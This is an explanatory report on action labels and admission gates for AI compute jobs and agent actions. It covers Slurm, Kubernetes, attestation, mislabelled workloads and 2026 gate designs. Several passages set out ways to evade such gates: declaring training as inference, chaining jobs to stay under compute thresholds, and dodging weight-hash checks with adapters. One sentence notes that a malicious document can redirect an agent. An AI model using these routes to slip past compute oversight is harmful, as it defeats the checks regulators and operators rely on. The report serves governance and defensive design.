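# Machine-readable action labels for AI compute jobs: what they can tell a gate before execution, and where they fail

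## What a gate can know before a compute job starts

Companies and laboratories train and run AI models on clusters, which are large groups of linked computers with specialised chips. Users submit compute jobs to a cluster instead of starting programs on its machines directly. A compute job is a unit of work, such as a training run, which changes a model's weights (the numbers it has learned), or an inference service, which runs a model with its weights fixed. Each job comes with a machine-readable description of who is asking, how many chips they want, for how long, and sometimes what kind of work it is. Each field in the description is called a descriptor. Because the description arrives before the work begins, an enforcement layer, called the gate, can use it to admit, hold or refuse the job. The same scheme works for a single action by an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools,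 when the tool carries a label such as "read-only".

Cluster operators have long used gates to allocate machines. Some people now hope the same gates could also enforce rules about AI, for example by stopping an unlicensed training run before it starts.

"Action classification metadata" is a reasonable name for such descriptions, but it is not an established standard, and the idea appears under several other names. *Execution Envelopes* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a shared record of who asks for what, because each service inside an AI platform now describes requests in its own way. For agents that run scientific computing jobs, *ASCEND* (2026) proposes an "action contract" with fields for the operation, project, site, resources and budget. *ZeroGate* (2026) uses the term "canonical action", and *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) uses "effect descriptor". The closest term in wording, "action classification",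 has a different meaning in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents. There it means sorting actions by how policy should treat them, for instance as always forbidden or as allowed only in some contexts.

### From submission to execution

Slurm, a scheduler that many research and AI clusters run, shows the usual order of events. According to the *Job Launch Design Guide* from SchedMD, Slurm's developer, a user's command first records what the job needs, such as the number of machines and tasks, and sends this record to a central controller along with the user's ID. Plugins may then alter the request. The controller checks that the options are valid for this user, works out whether the job has top priority, and either picks machines for it or queues it. The user almost immediately gets an allocation, a place in the queue or an error. A gate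 fits naturally at the plugin and validation steps. According to SchedMD's *Job State Codes*, a waiting job is "pending", usually with a code for the reason, and a job that overruns its time limit ends as a "timeout".

At this stage the controller grants only an allocation, which is a claim on machines. When the user launches a task with the command srun, the controller issues a signed credential for the machines that the task may use. The srun command sends that credential and the name of the executable to those machines, which check the signature and start the program. The controller takes no direct part in the launch, and the same user can launch further tasks inside the same allocation. A check on the allocation therefore covers the program only if someone has tied the two together. This is called binding, which means fixing a descriptor to the exact code, weights or data it describes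 so that nobody can swap them after the check.

Kubernetes, a system that many companies use to run software in containers, has an explicit gate made up of admission controllers. They intercept a request after the server has checked the requester's identity and permissions, but before it stores the result. Some controllers can change the request, while others can only accept or reject it. If any controller rejects the request, it fails.

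Kueue, a job queue that runs on Kubernetes, adds a way to hold jobs. Kueue's *Admission* describes how the software first reserves quota for a job, then waits for any further checks the site has configured, including custom ones. The job starts only after every check passes. Kueue returns the job to the queue for another try if there is a temporary shortage, and evicts it after a permanent failure until the user reactivates it. Admitting, holding and refusing jobs are therefore ordinary features of production software, but these gates mainly lack a trustworthy description of the work.

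They also have to be the only way to submit a job. *ASCEND* routes its agent's jobs through tools meant to validate each request, but the deployed agent kept ordinary shell access, and in the recorded case the job reached the scheduler through a plain Slurm command.

### Declaration, measurement and attestation

A declaration is a descriptor that the party requesting the job fills in. It takes little effort to write and can express anything, but it is only as reliable as whoever wrote it. In Kubernetes, for example, users can attach notes to a job for an image-policy service to read, including a request to "break glass" (override the policy in an emergency) with a ticket number. According to its documentation, Kubernetes does not validate these notes. If the policy service honours them without looking up the ticket, anyone who can write such a note can override the policy.

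Who declares a job depends on who checks the declaration. A customer declares to a cloud provider, while under an international agreement the operator of the chips would declare to an outside verifier. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) assumes that this verifier does not trust the declaration.

A measurement is a value that the machine or its operator reads, such as power drawn or chip-hours used. The submitter does not write it, but can influence it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) sorts the data that cloud providers hold by how far a customer could falsify it. Customers can fake much of their identifying information, such as names, billing addresses and IP addresses, but can hardly alter the billing records of hardware and hours. Power, network traffic and chip utilisation fall in between, because a customer can change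 those readings by reshaping the job, though this would probably reduce its performance. These readings do not exist until the job is running, so a gate cannot use them to decide whether the job should start.

An attestation is a signed statement by a device about which code or hardware is present. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the standard roles. A device produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises that evidence against a policy, and a relying party (here the gate) acts on the result. Normally no layer of the device attests to itself. Instead, an earlier layer measures it, which means recording the state of its code or memory, typically as a fingerprint. Code in read-only memory measures the program that starts the operating system, that program measures the operating system's kernel, and the kernel can measure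 an application.

Attestation can happen before a job starts, and the submitter cannot simply type in the answer. It establishes which code is on which chip, but not whether the code is harmless. *ZeroGate* makes the same distinction for agent actions. Its fingerprint shows that an action's details match the ones a reviewer approved, but not that the action is safe. Its record of the admission is also separate from the evidence of what then happened at the destination.

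These kinds of evidence support some of the descriptors that an AI rule might need much better than others. In the table, a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, the usual unit for the size of a training run.

| Descriptor | Before the start | During the run |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | The gate can establish the account; the person behind it takes a serious identity check | Little changes |
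| Location of the chips | The operator knows it for its own machines; an outsider needs separate proof | Little changes |
| Chips and hours | The gate can establish a ceiling and enforce it | The operator can measure actual use |
| FLOP budget | The gate can calculate a ceiling from chips, peak speed and hours | The operator can measure or estimate the total |
| Workload type | The gate has only the declaration | The operator can infer it from hardware readings |
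| Identity of model and data | The gate can establish it only with binding or attestation | The operator cannot check it without seeing code or data, or an attestation |
| Effects on the outside world | The gate can infer some from the request | The receiving system can record them as they happen |
| Purpose | The gate cannot check it | The operator cannot check it from the hardware |

The rows on size are the most reliable. Heim and colleagues describe two ways to fill them in. The theoretical method multiplies the chips' peak speed by the time the customer has them and by an assumed utilisation, the share of peak speed that the job achieves. The empirical method uses readings from the chips instead of an assumed utilisation. Both methods give an upper bound for any one job, because the customer may have split the chips between several small jobs.

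A gate can be much less certain of the workload type. A customer who requests tens of thousands of chips on a fast network probably means to train something large, but the size of a smaller request is less informative. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers collect declarations, test them with automated classifiers, and follow up where the classifier is unsure. Such classifiers exist, for example in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), but they need a running job. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists both reliable classification and resistance to customers who game it as unsolved.

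Cloud providers by design do not look inside a customer's code, and Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that a provider could not verify details about models and data without doing so. They thought chips with a sealed execution environment might offer a way around this by letting a customer prove one fact about a job without revealing anything else, though nobody had fully validated the method in production.

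Logic, as well as engineering, limits what a gate can know about a job's outside effects. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) considers a gatekeeper that must accept or reject a plan as it stands. Let P be the set of permissible plans and O the plans in P that the gatekeeper must admit. The gatekeeper then needs a set A that it can check, with O ⊆ A ⊆ P. If it must admit every permissible plan, so that O = P, a gate that always reaches a verdict is possible exactly when P is decidable, meaning that some procedure settles every case in finite time. Questions about what arbitrary programs will do generally have no such procedure.

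A gate is more practical if it doesn't try to predict what every job will do. It can admit a list of well-understood plans and either refuse the rest or run them in a sandbox that cuts off the network. The sandbox limits what a program can do even when the gate can't predict its behavior. Reading the job request more closely can't replace these measures. *ASCEND* warns that checks on the text of a job specification do not confine the program that the user submits.

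### Why the hardware cannot report a purpose

AI chips mostly multiply matrices. In each layer of a neural network, inference multiplies a matrix of inputs X by the layer's weights W to get Y = XW. Training does this too, then works backwards from a matrix G, which holds the rate at which the model's error changes with each entry of Y. It computes GWᵀ to pass the error back to the previous layer and XᵀG to find how the weights should change, then adjusts W. Training therefore takes roughly three multiplications for each one in inference, plus the weight update, and holds more data in memory. These differences affect timing, memory use and traffic between chips, which makes it possible to infer the workload type.

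A job's purpose leaves no such trace. Suppose one team fine-tunes a model (trains it further on a smaller set of data) to refuse requests for malware, and another fine-tunes a copy to comply. If both use the same code and the same quantity of text, the matrices have the same shapes and the operation counts match. Only the values in the matrices differ, and no counter records what those values mean. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the counters on an NVIDIA H100 chip track arithmetic operations, instructions, traffic over the chip's links, memory accesses and power. Power readings alone don't even distinguish AI training from climate simulation or molecular dynamics.

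### The evil bit

If the hardware cannot supply the answer, whoever submits the job has to declare it. The classic account of what goes wrong with this approach is an April Fools' joke, RFC 3514. *The Security Flag in the IPv4 Header* (Bellovin, 2003) proposes using the one unused bit in each internet packet's header to mark malicious traffic. Harmless packets carry a 0 in this "evil" bit, and attack programs must set it to 1. Firewalls must drop every incoming packet with the bit set, and must not drop the others.

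The evil bit works well as a format because it is precise, adds no overhead, and lets a firewall act before the packet does any harm. It fails because whoever must set it loses by setting it honestly. Bellovin's deadpan section on security notes that firewalls cannot do their job if faulty components leave the bit unset, and that legitimate users may lose service if those components set it wrongly.

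Submitters have a reason to mislabel a job as "training" or "inference" when the label affects a permit, a price or a place in the queue. A better schema does not solve this problem. Neither does a signature from the submitter, which proves who made the declaration but not that it is true. If the declaration is false, though, the signature helps an investigator assign blame.

Many wrong labels are honest mistakes, such as when someone copies last week's job script and forgets to change a field. Inspectors can also make mistakes, as in Kimpson's example, where an operator honestly declares three kinds of work but the inspectors record only one of them as their reference, so legitimate work later sets off alarms. Automatically comparing labels with other records catches many of these mistakes, because nobody has deliberately made the records agree.

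Vague labels are harder to catch than false ones because they may be true. Tallam's list of job kinds includes "maintenance task", which could cover almost anything. Even "inference" can be unclear. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and learns from their scores, so a job can spend much of its time on inference and still change the model's weights. The remedy is a narrower vocabulary with a rule for jobs that mix kinds of work.

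Neither remedy does much against deliberately false labels. A submitter who lies can pick a permitted value that the gate will accept and fill in the other fields to match, so the check needs evidence that the submitter does not control.

### A fine-tuning job with an inference label

Suppose a customer asks for 512 chips for 72 hours and declares the job as inference. In fact the job fine-tunes a model. Each chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak, about what an H100 manages in 16-bit arithmetic, and the job achieves 40% of that. The total is:

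512 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.40 × (72 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 5.3 × 10^22 FLOP

Before the job starts, the gate can establish the account, the 512 chips and the time limit. The chip count and time limit allow up to 36,864 chip-hours, or about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP if every chip ran at its peak throughout. The 40% is a guess until the job runs. Even the maximum is far below the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, so the job's size alone is no reason to look closer.

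These figures would be the same if the label were true, because a real inference service running on the same chips for the same three days would produce the same request and the same ceiling. A gate that checks identity and quota admits the job. A gate that also checks workload type admits it too, because the job is labeled "inference".

The request looks the same whether the customer is hiding a training run or is a team that serves a model by day, fine-tunes it at night on the same allocation, and has never thought about the field.

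## Job and model records that clusters already keep

Slurm's job records have more than a hundred fields, and none is for "training" or "inference". Sites that want to sort jobs by type have to adapt a field meant for something else. Davis (2018), in *Job categories for reporting*, asked Slurm's support staff how to report by kind of work, such as machine learning or computational chemistry, as well as by user and account. He had thought of making users supply a category and checking it with a plugin, but couldn't see how to get the category into the accounting database. A support engineer suggested the workload characterization key, or wckey, and Davis replied that it looked perfect.

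SchedMD's *Workload Characterization Key (WCKey) Management* describes the wckey, despite its name, as a label for accounting. Slurm charges each job to one account, such as a physics department, while the wckey lets a manager add up what a climate project used across several departments. A site can create keys named "training" and "inference", but the names have no meaning in Slurm.

### What users declare and what Slurm measures

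Users usually submit work as a batch script, a short file of commands, with options that describe the job. SchedMD's *sbatch* lists these options, and SchedMD's *sacct* lists what the accounting database can hold afterwards. The main fields are:

| Field | Where the value comes from | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Declared; Slurm can check that the user belongs to it | The bill |
| Wckey | Declared, or the user's default | The bill |
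| Job name and comment | Declared | The action, if the user chooses to describe it |
| Time limit | Declared, then enforced | The size of the request |
| Machines, chips and memory requested | Declared | The size of the request |
| Machines, chips and memory allocated | Recorded by Slurm | The bill |
| Submit command and batch script | Copied from the submission | Part of the action |
| Elapsed time | Measured | The bill |
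| Processor time, peak memory, disk traffic, energy | Measured | Resource use |
| Exit code | Returned by the job's own script | The outcome, according to the job |
| Administrator's comment | Written by the site | Anything the site wants to record |

Slurm records the resources a job requests separately from those it is allocated. In one of SchedMD's examples, a user asks for three processors and gets four because Slurm allocates whole cores. Tallam proposes the same separation for AI platforms.

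Slurm's "CPUTime" field is the elapsed time multiplied by the number of processors, so it rises even when the processors sit idle. "TotalCPU" counts the time they worked, but can leave out part of the program if Slurm interrupts it. The energy figure is accurate only if the job had its machines to itself. A zero can mean that the system didn't collect the number. Users can also affect the measurements by choosing how often Slurm samples their job. None of the standard fields counts arithmetic operations or names a model or data set.

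The batch script is the closest thing to a description of the action, and a site can choose to store it. But the script often identifies the program only by name and location, as in "python train.py", and Slurm copies none of the user's other files. The user can therefore edit the program while the job waits in the queue without changing the stored script.

### Rejecting a job at submission

SchedMD's *Job Submit Plugin API* describes the hook a gate would use. For every submission command, Slurm's controller passes the user's options to the plugin before filling in defaults, so the plugin can distinguish values the user chose from those left blank. The plugin can log the request, change it, or reject it with a message. SchedMD's example rejects any job that doesn't specify a number of machines, and a sample plugin rejects any without a time limit. According to documentation quoted in SchedMD's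 *scancel gpu jobs when gpu is not requested*, Slurm uses no submission plugins by default, so a site has to set one up.

A site could use the same few lines of code to require a workload type. There are three complications:

- The usual kind of plugin, a script in the language Lua, runs while the controller holds internal locks, and only one copy can run at a time. It has to finish quickly, which rules out reading a large model file or waiting for a slow outside service. The plugin could instead put the job on hold and let another program release it.
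- Some commands request machines without sending a script. For those jobs, the plugin has only the declared options to go on.
- Users can change some fields after submission. The comment, for example, stays editable while the job runs. Slurm calls a second hook for changes, and the gate has to check there too.

Sites can also enforce wckeys, which makes Slurm reject any key that an administrator hasn't registered for that user. Without enforcement, a typo silently creates a new key. If the user names no key, Slurm applies the user's default and marks it with an asterisk, so a manager can see who chose a key. Enforcement could restrict a "training" key to certain people, but it can't detect when someone who holds more than one key picks the wrong one.

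In SchedMD's *Guidance for the use of TrackWCKey*, an administrator describes Slurm's wckey as "simply a tag which users may or may not attach to their jobs". In SchedMD's *Charge back for specific users*, Slurm's support staff say a site could rely on users to enter the right key, but would probably do better to set it automatically from the partition, the group of machines the job requests.

The same approach would work for AI jobs. If a site reserves one partition for inference and blocks jobs there from saving new weights, the "inference" label follows from where the job runs, and the user doesn't need to declare it.

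### Kubernetes labels and policies

Kubernetes also has labels, which *Labels and Selectors* describes as pairs such as "environment: production". Users choose them and can change them at any time, and the core system doesn't interpret them. They are declarations, and most describe how a team organises its software.

Labels that other software depends on are more likely to stay accurate than labels that exist only for a report. For example, a Kubernetes service matches labels to find the containers that should receive its traffic. If a label is wrong, requests go to the wrong place or nowhere, and the team soon notices. Even so, a training job could carry the label of an inference service.

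Admission policies can check labels before Kubernetes picks a machine. Kubernetes' *Explore Validating and Mutating Admission Policies* shows how an administrator writes a rule as a short expression, such as one requiring a deployment to have at least two copies or one requiring it to carry a certain label. If a request breaks the rule, Kubernetes can deny the request, warn the user or record the violation in the audit log. A new rule doesn't affect anything that already exists.

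Other policies fill in missing labels. The tutorial's policy sets a default security level for each new namespace (a division of the cluster), but the tutorial shows that a user can override it by setting the same label to "privileged". Anyone with full access to a namespace can also edit most of its labels later. To enforce a value, a site needs a second policy that rejects any other value.

Kubernetes can also check a job's software, using an optional controller that sends the list of container images (packaged programs) to an outside policy service. A request can identify an image by a name and version, such as "myimage:v1", or by a SHA-256 digest, a fingerprint of the contents. Only the digest binds the request to specific contents, because a name and version can later point to different ones. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the check leaves out images that a job mounts as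 storage volumes, which are a convenient way to deliver model weights. A gate can therefore approve a program without checking which model it runs. The sample configuration also admits every image if the policy service is down.

### How accurately people fill in job fields

The best evidence on honest mistakes comes from time limits, because schedulers record both the limit the user set and the actual run time. *Predicting batch queue job wait times for informed scheduling* (2022) found that users' limits exceeded actual run times by about 8 times on average on ARCHER2, a British supercomputer, and by about 6 times on Cirrus, a smaller one. *Job Scheduling in High Performance Computing* (2021) defines accuracy as the actual run time divided by the estimate, and reports that it averages below 60% on many production systems.

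These figures differ partly because one averages runtime divided by the time limit, and the other averages the limit divided by runtime. If two jobs each have a 10-hour limit, and one runs for 9 hours while the other crashes after 30 minutes, the average accuracy is (0.9 + 0.05) / 2, or about 48%. The average overestimate is (1.1 + 20) / 2, or more than 10 times. A few jobs that crash early can make users look much worse at estimating than they are.

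Still, users do ask for more time than their jobs need, and with good reason, because Slurm kills a job that reaches its time limit. *Considering Time in Designing Large-Scale Systems for Scientific Computing* (2015) reports interviews with scientists who pad their limits because run times vary, for example when another user's job slows down the shared file system. One of them had no good way of dealing with failed jobs. A user whose job is killed can lose the work, the time spent waiting in the queue and part of their allocation.

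Let L be the time lost if the job is killed, and w the time lost by requesting one more hour, mainly to a longer wait in the queue. The extra hour is worth requesting if it lowers the chance that the job is killed by more than w/L. If a killed job loses 10 hours of work and the extra hour adds 3 minutes of waiting, w/L is 0.05/10, or 0.5%. A careful user therefore keeps adding hours until the risk is tiny. *SafeWall* (2026) describes the limits as rounded, conservative upper bounds, and warns that replacing them with predictions could be catastrophic for jobs whose run time the software underestimates.

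Memory requests show the same pattern:

- At a French physics computing centre, jobs had reserved 95% of the memory but used only 50%, according to *IN2P3 Computing Center 2024 Workload Dataset* (2026). The centre expects this, and promises jobs more memory than it has.
- *Enabling users to work sustainably on shared institute computing resources* (2026) looked at jobs on the VISPA cluster from June to August 2025. Fewer than half used at least 50% of what they had requested. The operators now show users what similar past jobs needed just before they submit a new one.

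The evidence for AI chips is less direct. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) reports that a GPU cluster monitored for 10 days averaged 29% compute utilisation, even though jobs requesting several chips waited a median of two days. A ceiling calculated from chips and hours can therefore be far above the computing that gets done, but this cluster-wide average doesn't show how much any one user over-requested.

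The job in the previous section has 512 chips for 72 hours and a ceiling of 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. If the 72-hour limit is 8 times longer than the job needs, the job finishes in 9 hours. At 40% of peak speed, it performs about 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP, one twentieth of the ceiling. For a rule with a size threshold, overestimating is the safer error. The gate will stop some small jobs unnecessarily, but a job can't run past the time limit that the gate approved.

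Large jobs may also come with better estimates. *TARE* (2026) also finds that users overestimate in aggregate, but that their estimates become especially valuable for the jobs that use the most resources. AI rules mostly target those jobs. The evidence could be better, though, because many of the older public data sets have vanished or gone out of date (*Evaluating Runtime Prediction and Conservative Walltime Policies in HPC Systems*, 2026). Newer ones are much larger, with 24 million jobs from Japan's Fugaku and about 11 million from Eagle, an American machine.

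All of this is only a rough guide to how people would fill in a workload type, because a run time is a forecast, whereas users generally know whether they are training a model. But honest people would probably still err in whichever direction causes them less trouble. If labeling a job "training" triggers a week of review, people with borderline jobs will choose "inference". If the site kills any "inference" job that changes weights, they will choose "training" to be safe.

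### Finding out what a job ran

Job names can't substitute for a workload type. If the user doesn't choose a name, Slurm uses the script's name, or "sbatch" if the script didn't come from a file. A job called "run.sh" could be any type of workload, even if the user isn't trying to hide what it does.

Some centres therefore record the programs that jobs launch. XALT, a tool developed at American supercomputing centres, logs each executable and the libraries it uses. Fuzzy hashes, which give similar values for similar files, can help match a renamed or slightly altered program to a known one. These methods work well for traditional scientific software, where each program usually does one kind of calculation, but they are less useful for AI. The executable is often just Python, and the main library is often PyTorch, which people use for both training and inference. The only difference between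 the two may be a few lines in the user's own code or a setting in a configuration file.

All these records also arrive too late for a gate to use on the job they describe, but it can use them when deciding on the next job. A site could compare the label on a user's new job with what that user's similar jobs did before, much as VISPA does for memory.

### Records of the model

The other half of the description is the model. The simplest of the existing ways to identify and document one is to hash the file that holds its weights. SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Anyone with the file can repeat the calculation, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The hash proves which file the job loaded if trusted software computes it while loading the weights, but a hash that the user types into a form is only a declaration.

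Checking a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each means hashing 140 gigabytes, which takes 70 seconds at 2 gigabytes per second. That delay is negligible for a job that will run for days, but much too long for a Slurm submission plugin.

A model's hash doesn't show what the model can do. Two models with nearly the same abilities have unrelated hashes. Fine-tuning a model also produces an unrelated hash, even if it changes a single weight by the smallest possible amount. So does converting the file to another format or rounding the weights, usually with little effect on what the model does. A list of banned hashes is therefore easy to evade. A list of approved hashes is more robust because any altered file fails the check, but somebody has to approve every legitimate new version.

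A model's behaviour can also change without changing the hash of its original weight file. A common way to fine-tune is to freeze the original weight matrix W and train two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model uses W + BA. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and an inner dimension of 16, B and A together hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W. They are stored in a separate small file called an adapter. A gate that checks only the original file will therefore miss the fine-tuning, so the record has to include the hash of every file that contributes weights.

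The weights that a training job will produce don't exist before it runs, so the gate can't check their hash. It can check only the hashes of the inputs, which are the code, the data and, unless the run starts from scratch, the starting model.

In a signed model, the developer signs a list of the files and their hashes. The signature shows who vouched for those exact files and that nobody has altered them since, but not that the model is safe.

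A bill of materials for AI lists a model's components, such as its parent model, data sets and software libraries, as well as its licences. CycloneDX and SPDX, two widely used formats for software bills of materials, now have fields for this. Anyone with the files can check the hashes in the list, but it is much harder to check that the list is complete, because if a developer leaves out a data set, the remaining entries don't show that it is missing.

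Model cards come closest to describing what a model can do. A model card is a short document that covers a model's intended uses, test results and known limitations, and the law now requires some developers to document this information. But the developer writes the card, and Heim and colleagues count evaluations among the details that a cloud provider can't verify from outside. The card also describes the model as it was when tested, so the results may no longer hold after fine-tuning.

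### What an action label would add

Much of a new label would repeat what clusters already record. The scheduler stores the user, account, chips and time limit, and a container platform can store the program's digest. Copying these fields into the label creates a second version that can differ from the first, so it would be better for the label to refer to the job's ID instead.

Existing records don't connect the job to the model. A useful label would record whether the job will change any weights, which weight files it will load, including adapters, and where it will save new ones. It would also identify any earlier job that this one continues.

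That last field matters because a training run can span several jobs. A team can save the weights at the end of each day and load them the next morning, and Slurm has an option that starts a job only after an earlier one succeeds. A 24-hour job on 16,384 chips of the same kind as before, running at 40% of peak speed, performs about 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Eighteen such jobs in a row exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A gate that checks each job separately would admit all eighteen, but it could track the growing total if it could follow the chain.

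The label would still be a declaration, but a site could enforce parts of it. If a job declares that it will only run a certain model, the site can check the model's hash, give the job read-only access to the weights and provide nowhere to save new ones. Someone trying to cheat could send new weights out over the network, so the site would also have to restrict outbound traffic. The team that serves a model by day and fine-tunes it at night would learn that its label was wrong on the first night, when the job failed to save the new weights.

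## Descriptions attached to execution requests: two designs from 2026

Two designs from 2026 would attach a full description to every request, so that nobody has to piece one together from job names, labels and scripts. Tallam's execution envelope, proposed in May, only records the request. *Computation Is Not Authority* (Das, September 2026) proposes a gate that blocks every consequential action until it passes two separate checks.

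### The execution envelope

An AI platform generally identifies callers the same way across its services, but each service describes requests in its own format. Anyone who adds logging, billing or a policy check has to interpret every format again.

The envelope is an internal object that the platform builds from each request before a service acts on it. Users keep sending the same requests as before. The envelope has seven families of fields:

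- **Caller:** the user or service making the request, its organisation, a request ID and the time.
- **Execution:** the kind of work, such as deployment or inference, and the names of the service and operation.
- **Scope:** the workspace, application, job or session that the request belongs to, if any.
- **Governance:** optional hints about auditing, sensitivity or guardrails.
- **Requested resources:** the chips, memory, time limit and priority that the caller asked for.
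- **Granted resources:** what the platform allocated after its own checks.
- **Resolution:** where the work ended up, such as the backend and the routing target.

Keeping the request separate from the grant preserves information that many systems discard. If a user asks for 8 chips and the platform replaces that number with the 4 it had free, nobody can later tell whether the user wanted 4 or the platform ran short. Slurm already separates the request from the grant for machines and memory. Tallam extends this to the software engine, since a platform may validate or change that choice too.

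Four rules keep the record trustworthy. Nobody may change the description of the request after admission, although services can add notes. Slurm's editable comment field would break this rule. Services may fill in the grant and the resolution, but they can't rewrite the request to match. One ID links the envelope to the grant and later logs. Fields that only one service needs go in a separate, clearly named block, so they don't change the meaning of the shared fields.

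In Tallam's example, an administrator asks to deploy a particular model on vLLM, a widely used inference engine, with one full GPU, a preferred location and a hint that the event needs auditing. At *admission*, the platform copies all of this into the envelope, along with the administrator's identity. It has not yet determined whether it can meet the request.

The envelope becomes *resolved* once the serving software has validated the request and added the engine, the routing and the allocation, which in this example is smaller than the administrator wanted. It becomes *finalized* when the deployment has an ID and an address. If a step fails, the envelope ends as *failed*, with the stage and the reason. The grant stays blank if the platform never made one, so an operator can distinguish a request that never got chips from a deployment that got them and failed later.

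Tallam chose deployment as the first test because deployment requests already list their resources in detail and have a clear starting point. Tool calls by agents are harder because it is less obvious where one execution ends and the next begins.

### An envelope for the 512-chip job

Suppose the customer who labels a fine-tuning job as inference asks for 512 chips, but the platform has only 384 free and the customer accepts them. The envelope would look like this:

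| Field family | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | Customer's account, request ID, time | The platform, from the login |
| Execution | Kind: inference | The customer |
| Scope | Customer's project | The customer; the platform can check membership |
| Governance | Standard audit level | The platform's default |
| Requested resources | 512 chips, 72 hours | The customer |
| Granted resources | 384 chips, 72 hours | The platform |
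| Resolution | Cluster, machines and container runtime | The platform |

The smaller grant lowers the job's ceiling from 1.3 × 10^23 to 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP. A rule about size should use the grant, because the customer can't use chips it never received. The request is still worth keeping, because it shows what the customer was trying to do.

The label for the kind of work is more reliable in Tallam's deployment example than in the 512-chip job. In Tallam's example, the label follows from the service that received the request, and the platform itself starts the inference engine. In the 512-chip job, the customer supplies a container with its own code, and the platform has only the customer's description of what the code does. Both envelopes could contain the same label, so a platform should also record whether it determined the label itself or copied it from the customer.

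The standard fields also don't cover which weight files the job loads or whether it will change them. A platform could put that information in a service-specific block, though it would still be a declaration.

None of the four rules detects the false label, but they do preserve it. If power or memory readings later suggest training, the operator can use the shared ID to compare them with the original declaration, which the customer can no longer change from "inference" to "training".

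### Why the envelope isn't a permit

Tallam deliberately gives the envelope no decision-making power. Existing authorization systems still control who may do what, and the envelope gives them a uniform description to read. Teams that only need consistent records often set out to build a new scheduler or permission system, which is a much larger and riskier project. The software that receives a request also lacks information about which machines are free and what each service can support, so it can't guarantee an allocation.

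Tallam warns that people may still mistake the envelope for a permission. The word "granted" makes this mistake easy. In the 512-chip job, it means that the platform had 384 chips to spare, but an engineer who sees it in a log might think somebody had approved the work. Other software could also treat a routine allocation as a policy approval that nobody had given.

The opposite risk is that nobody uses the envelope. Tallam suggests judging it by how many services can produce it, whether it preserves both the request and the grant, whether a platform can add it without changing existing behaviour, whether other software relies on it, and whether it can take new fields without cluttering the shared ones. Tallam reports no measurements for any of these sensible tests. The paper includes a schema and sample envelopes, which show that the format is workable but not that it saves effort. Tallam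 works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI software to businesses and so has an interest in how such platforms develop.

### Das's gate at the point of effect

Das starts from the principle that permission to compute something isn't permission to act on the result. An agent may work out a refund, for example, without having the authority to pay it. The design has four main parts, which a $50 refund illustrates:

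1. The agent's proposed refund becomes a **candidate act**, with a descriptor that names the agent, tool, function, amount, purpose, destination and expiry time, among other things. Software computes a digest of the fields that matter.
2. The act stays in a **non-effective state**. It can sit in a queue and undergo checks, but no money moves.
3. A **protected enforcement domain**, such as a sealed area of a processor or a separate security module, checks the descriptor against policy. If the act passes, the domain records the result and issues a single-use authorization for that exact digest.
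4. The **finality sink** is the component that can actually send the refund. It recomputes the digest, checks that the authorization is current, unused and meant for this sink, uses it up and sends the money.

The second check covers changes made after the first. If someone turns the $50 into $5,000, the digest no longer matches. If an administrator withdraws the tool between the two checks, the sink detects that the authorization is out of date. A stolen copy of the authorization is not enough, because in Das's test software the sink also requires the holder to prove possession of a secret key. If information is missing or a check times out, the request is denied.

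This is binding in the strict sense, and it would close the gap in Slurm between approving an allocation and launching a program inside it. But the sink has to control the only route to the effect. A firewall that inspects refunds doesn't meet this condition if the agent can also reach the payment service through a browser.

For a compute job, the gate could sit at the exit or at the launch. Das's example for AI chips puts it at the exit, where the system holds finished results in protected memory until the sink releases them. By then, the 512-chip job would already have done its training. The gate could still stop the customer from taking the new weights, but if the same job also served the fine-tuned model, the output leaving the chips would be ordinary text. To prevent the training, the operator would have to treat the launch as the candidate act and make the scheduler the sink, which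 Das's definition is broad enough to allow.

### Where the values come from

The draft's first version, *Hardware-Rooted Execution Finality* (Das, 2026), has the fullest list of conditions. The table below groups related conditions. Das leaves the source of most values to whoever builds the system, so the second and third columns give the most likely arrangement.

| Condition | Who supplies the value | How the gate could verify it |
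|---|---|---|
| User, application and agent | The login system | Check the credential |
| Model, code and runtime state | The device, through attestation | Compare signed measurements with approved ones |
| Tool, function and arguments | The agent, in its proposed call | Read the call, then compare its digest at the sink |
| Kind of effect, such as a payment | The tool's developer or the policy's author | Test the tool, or trust the description |
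| Origin of the instruction | The software that runs the agent | Trace it, if that software tracks where text came from |
| Purpose | The user or the agent | No direct check; infer it from other records |
| Destination | The agent, in its proposed call | Let the sink control the connection |
| Jurisdiction and data residency | The hosting provider | Seek separate proof of location, or trust the provider |
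| Type and precision of data | The data's owner | Inspect what leaves; track values derived from it |
| Policy and revocation versions | The gate's operator | Compare with the current versions |
| Expiry and previous use | The requesting software and the gate | Use the gate's own clock and records |
| Identity of the sink | The authorization | Let the sink compare it with its own identity |
| Running totals, such as past disclosures | The gate | Count them, if every act passes through the gate |

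The gate can check policy versions, expiry and previous use most reliably, because its operator controls those values. It can also verify the tool and arguments, because it will execute the proposed call itself. The call's effects are much harder to verify. A harmless-looking function may have side effects, and the usual evidence about those is a label from the tool's developer.

According to *AI Identity* (2026), current identity checks authenticate an agent's credential but not the model weights or instructions behind it. An agent with a valid credential can still act outside its task after passing the check if a malicious document redirects it. Attestation could identify the model, but it couldn't predict the agent's next action.

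Das has published test software, which passed all 58 of its tests, including tests for altered acts, reused authorizations, the wrong sink and outdated policies. In one test, only one of 100 simultaneous attempts to use the same authorization succeeded. The complete sequence took a median of 0.39 milliseconds, excluding network traffic and the action itself, so simple checks of this kind needn't slow an agent down noticeably.

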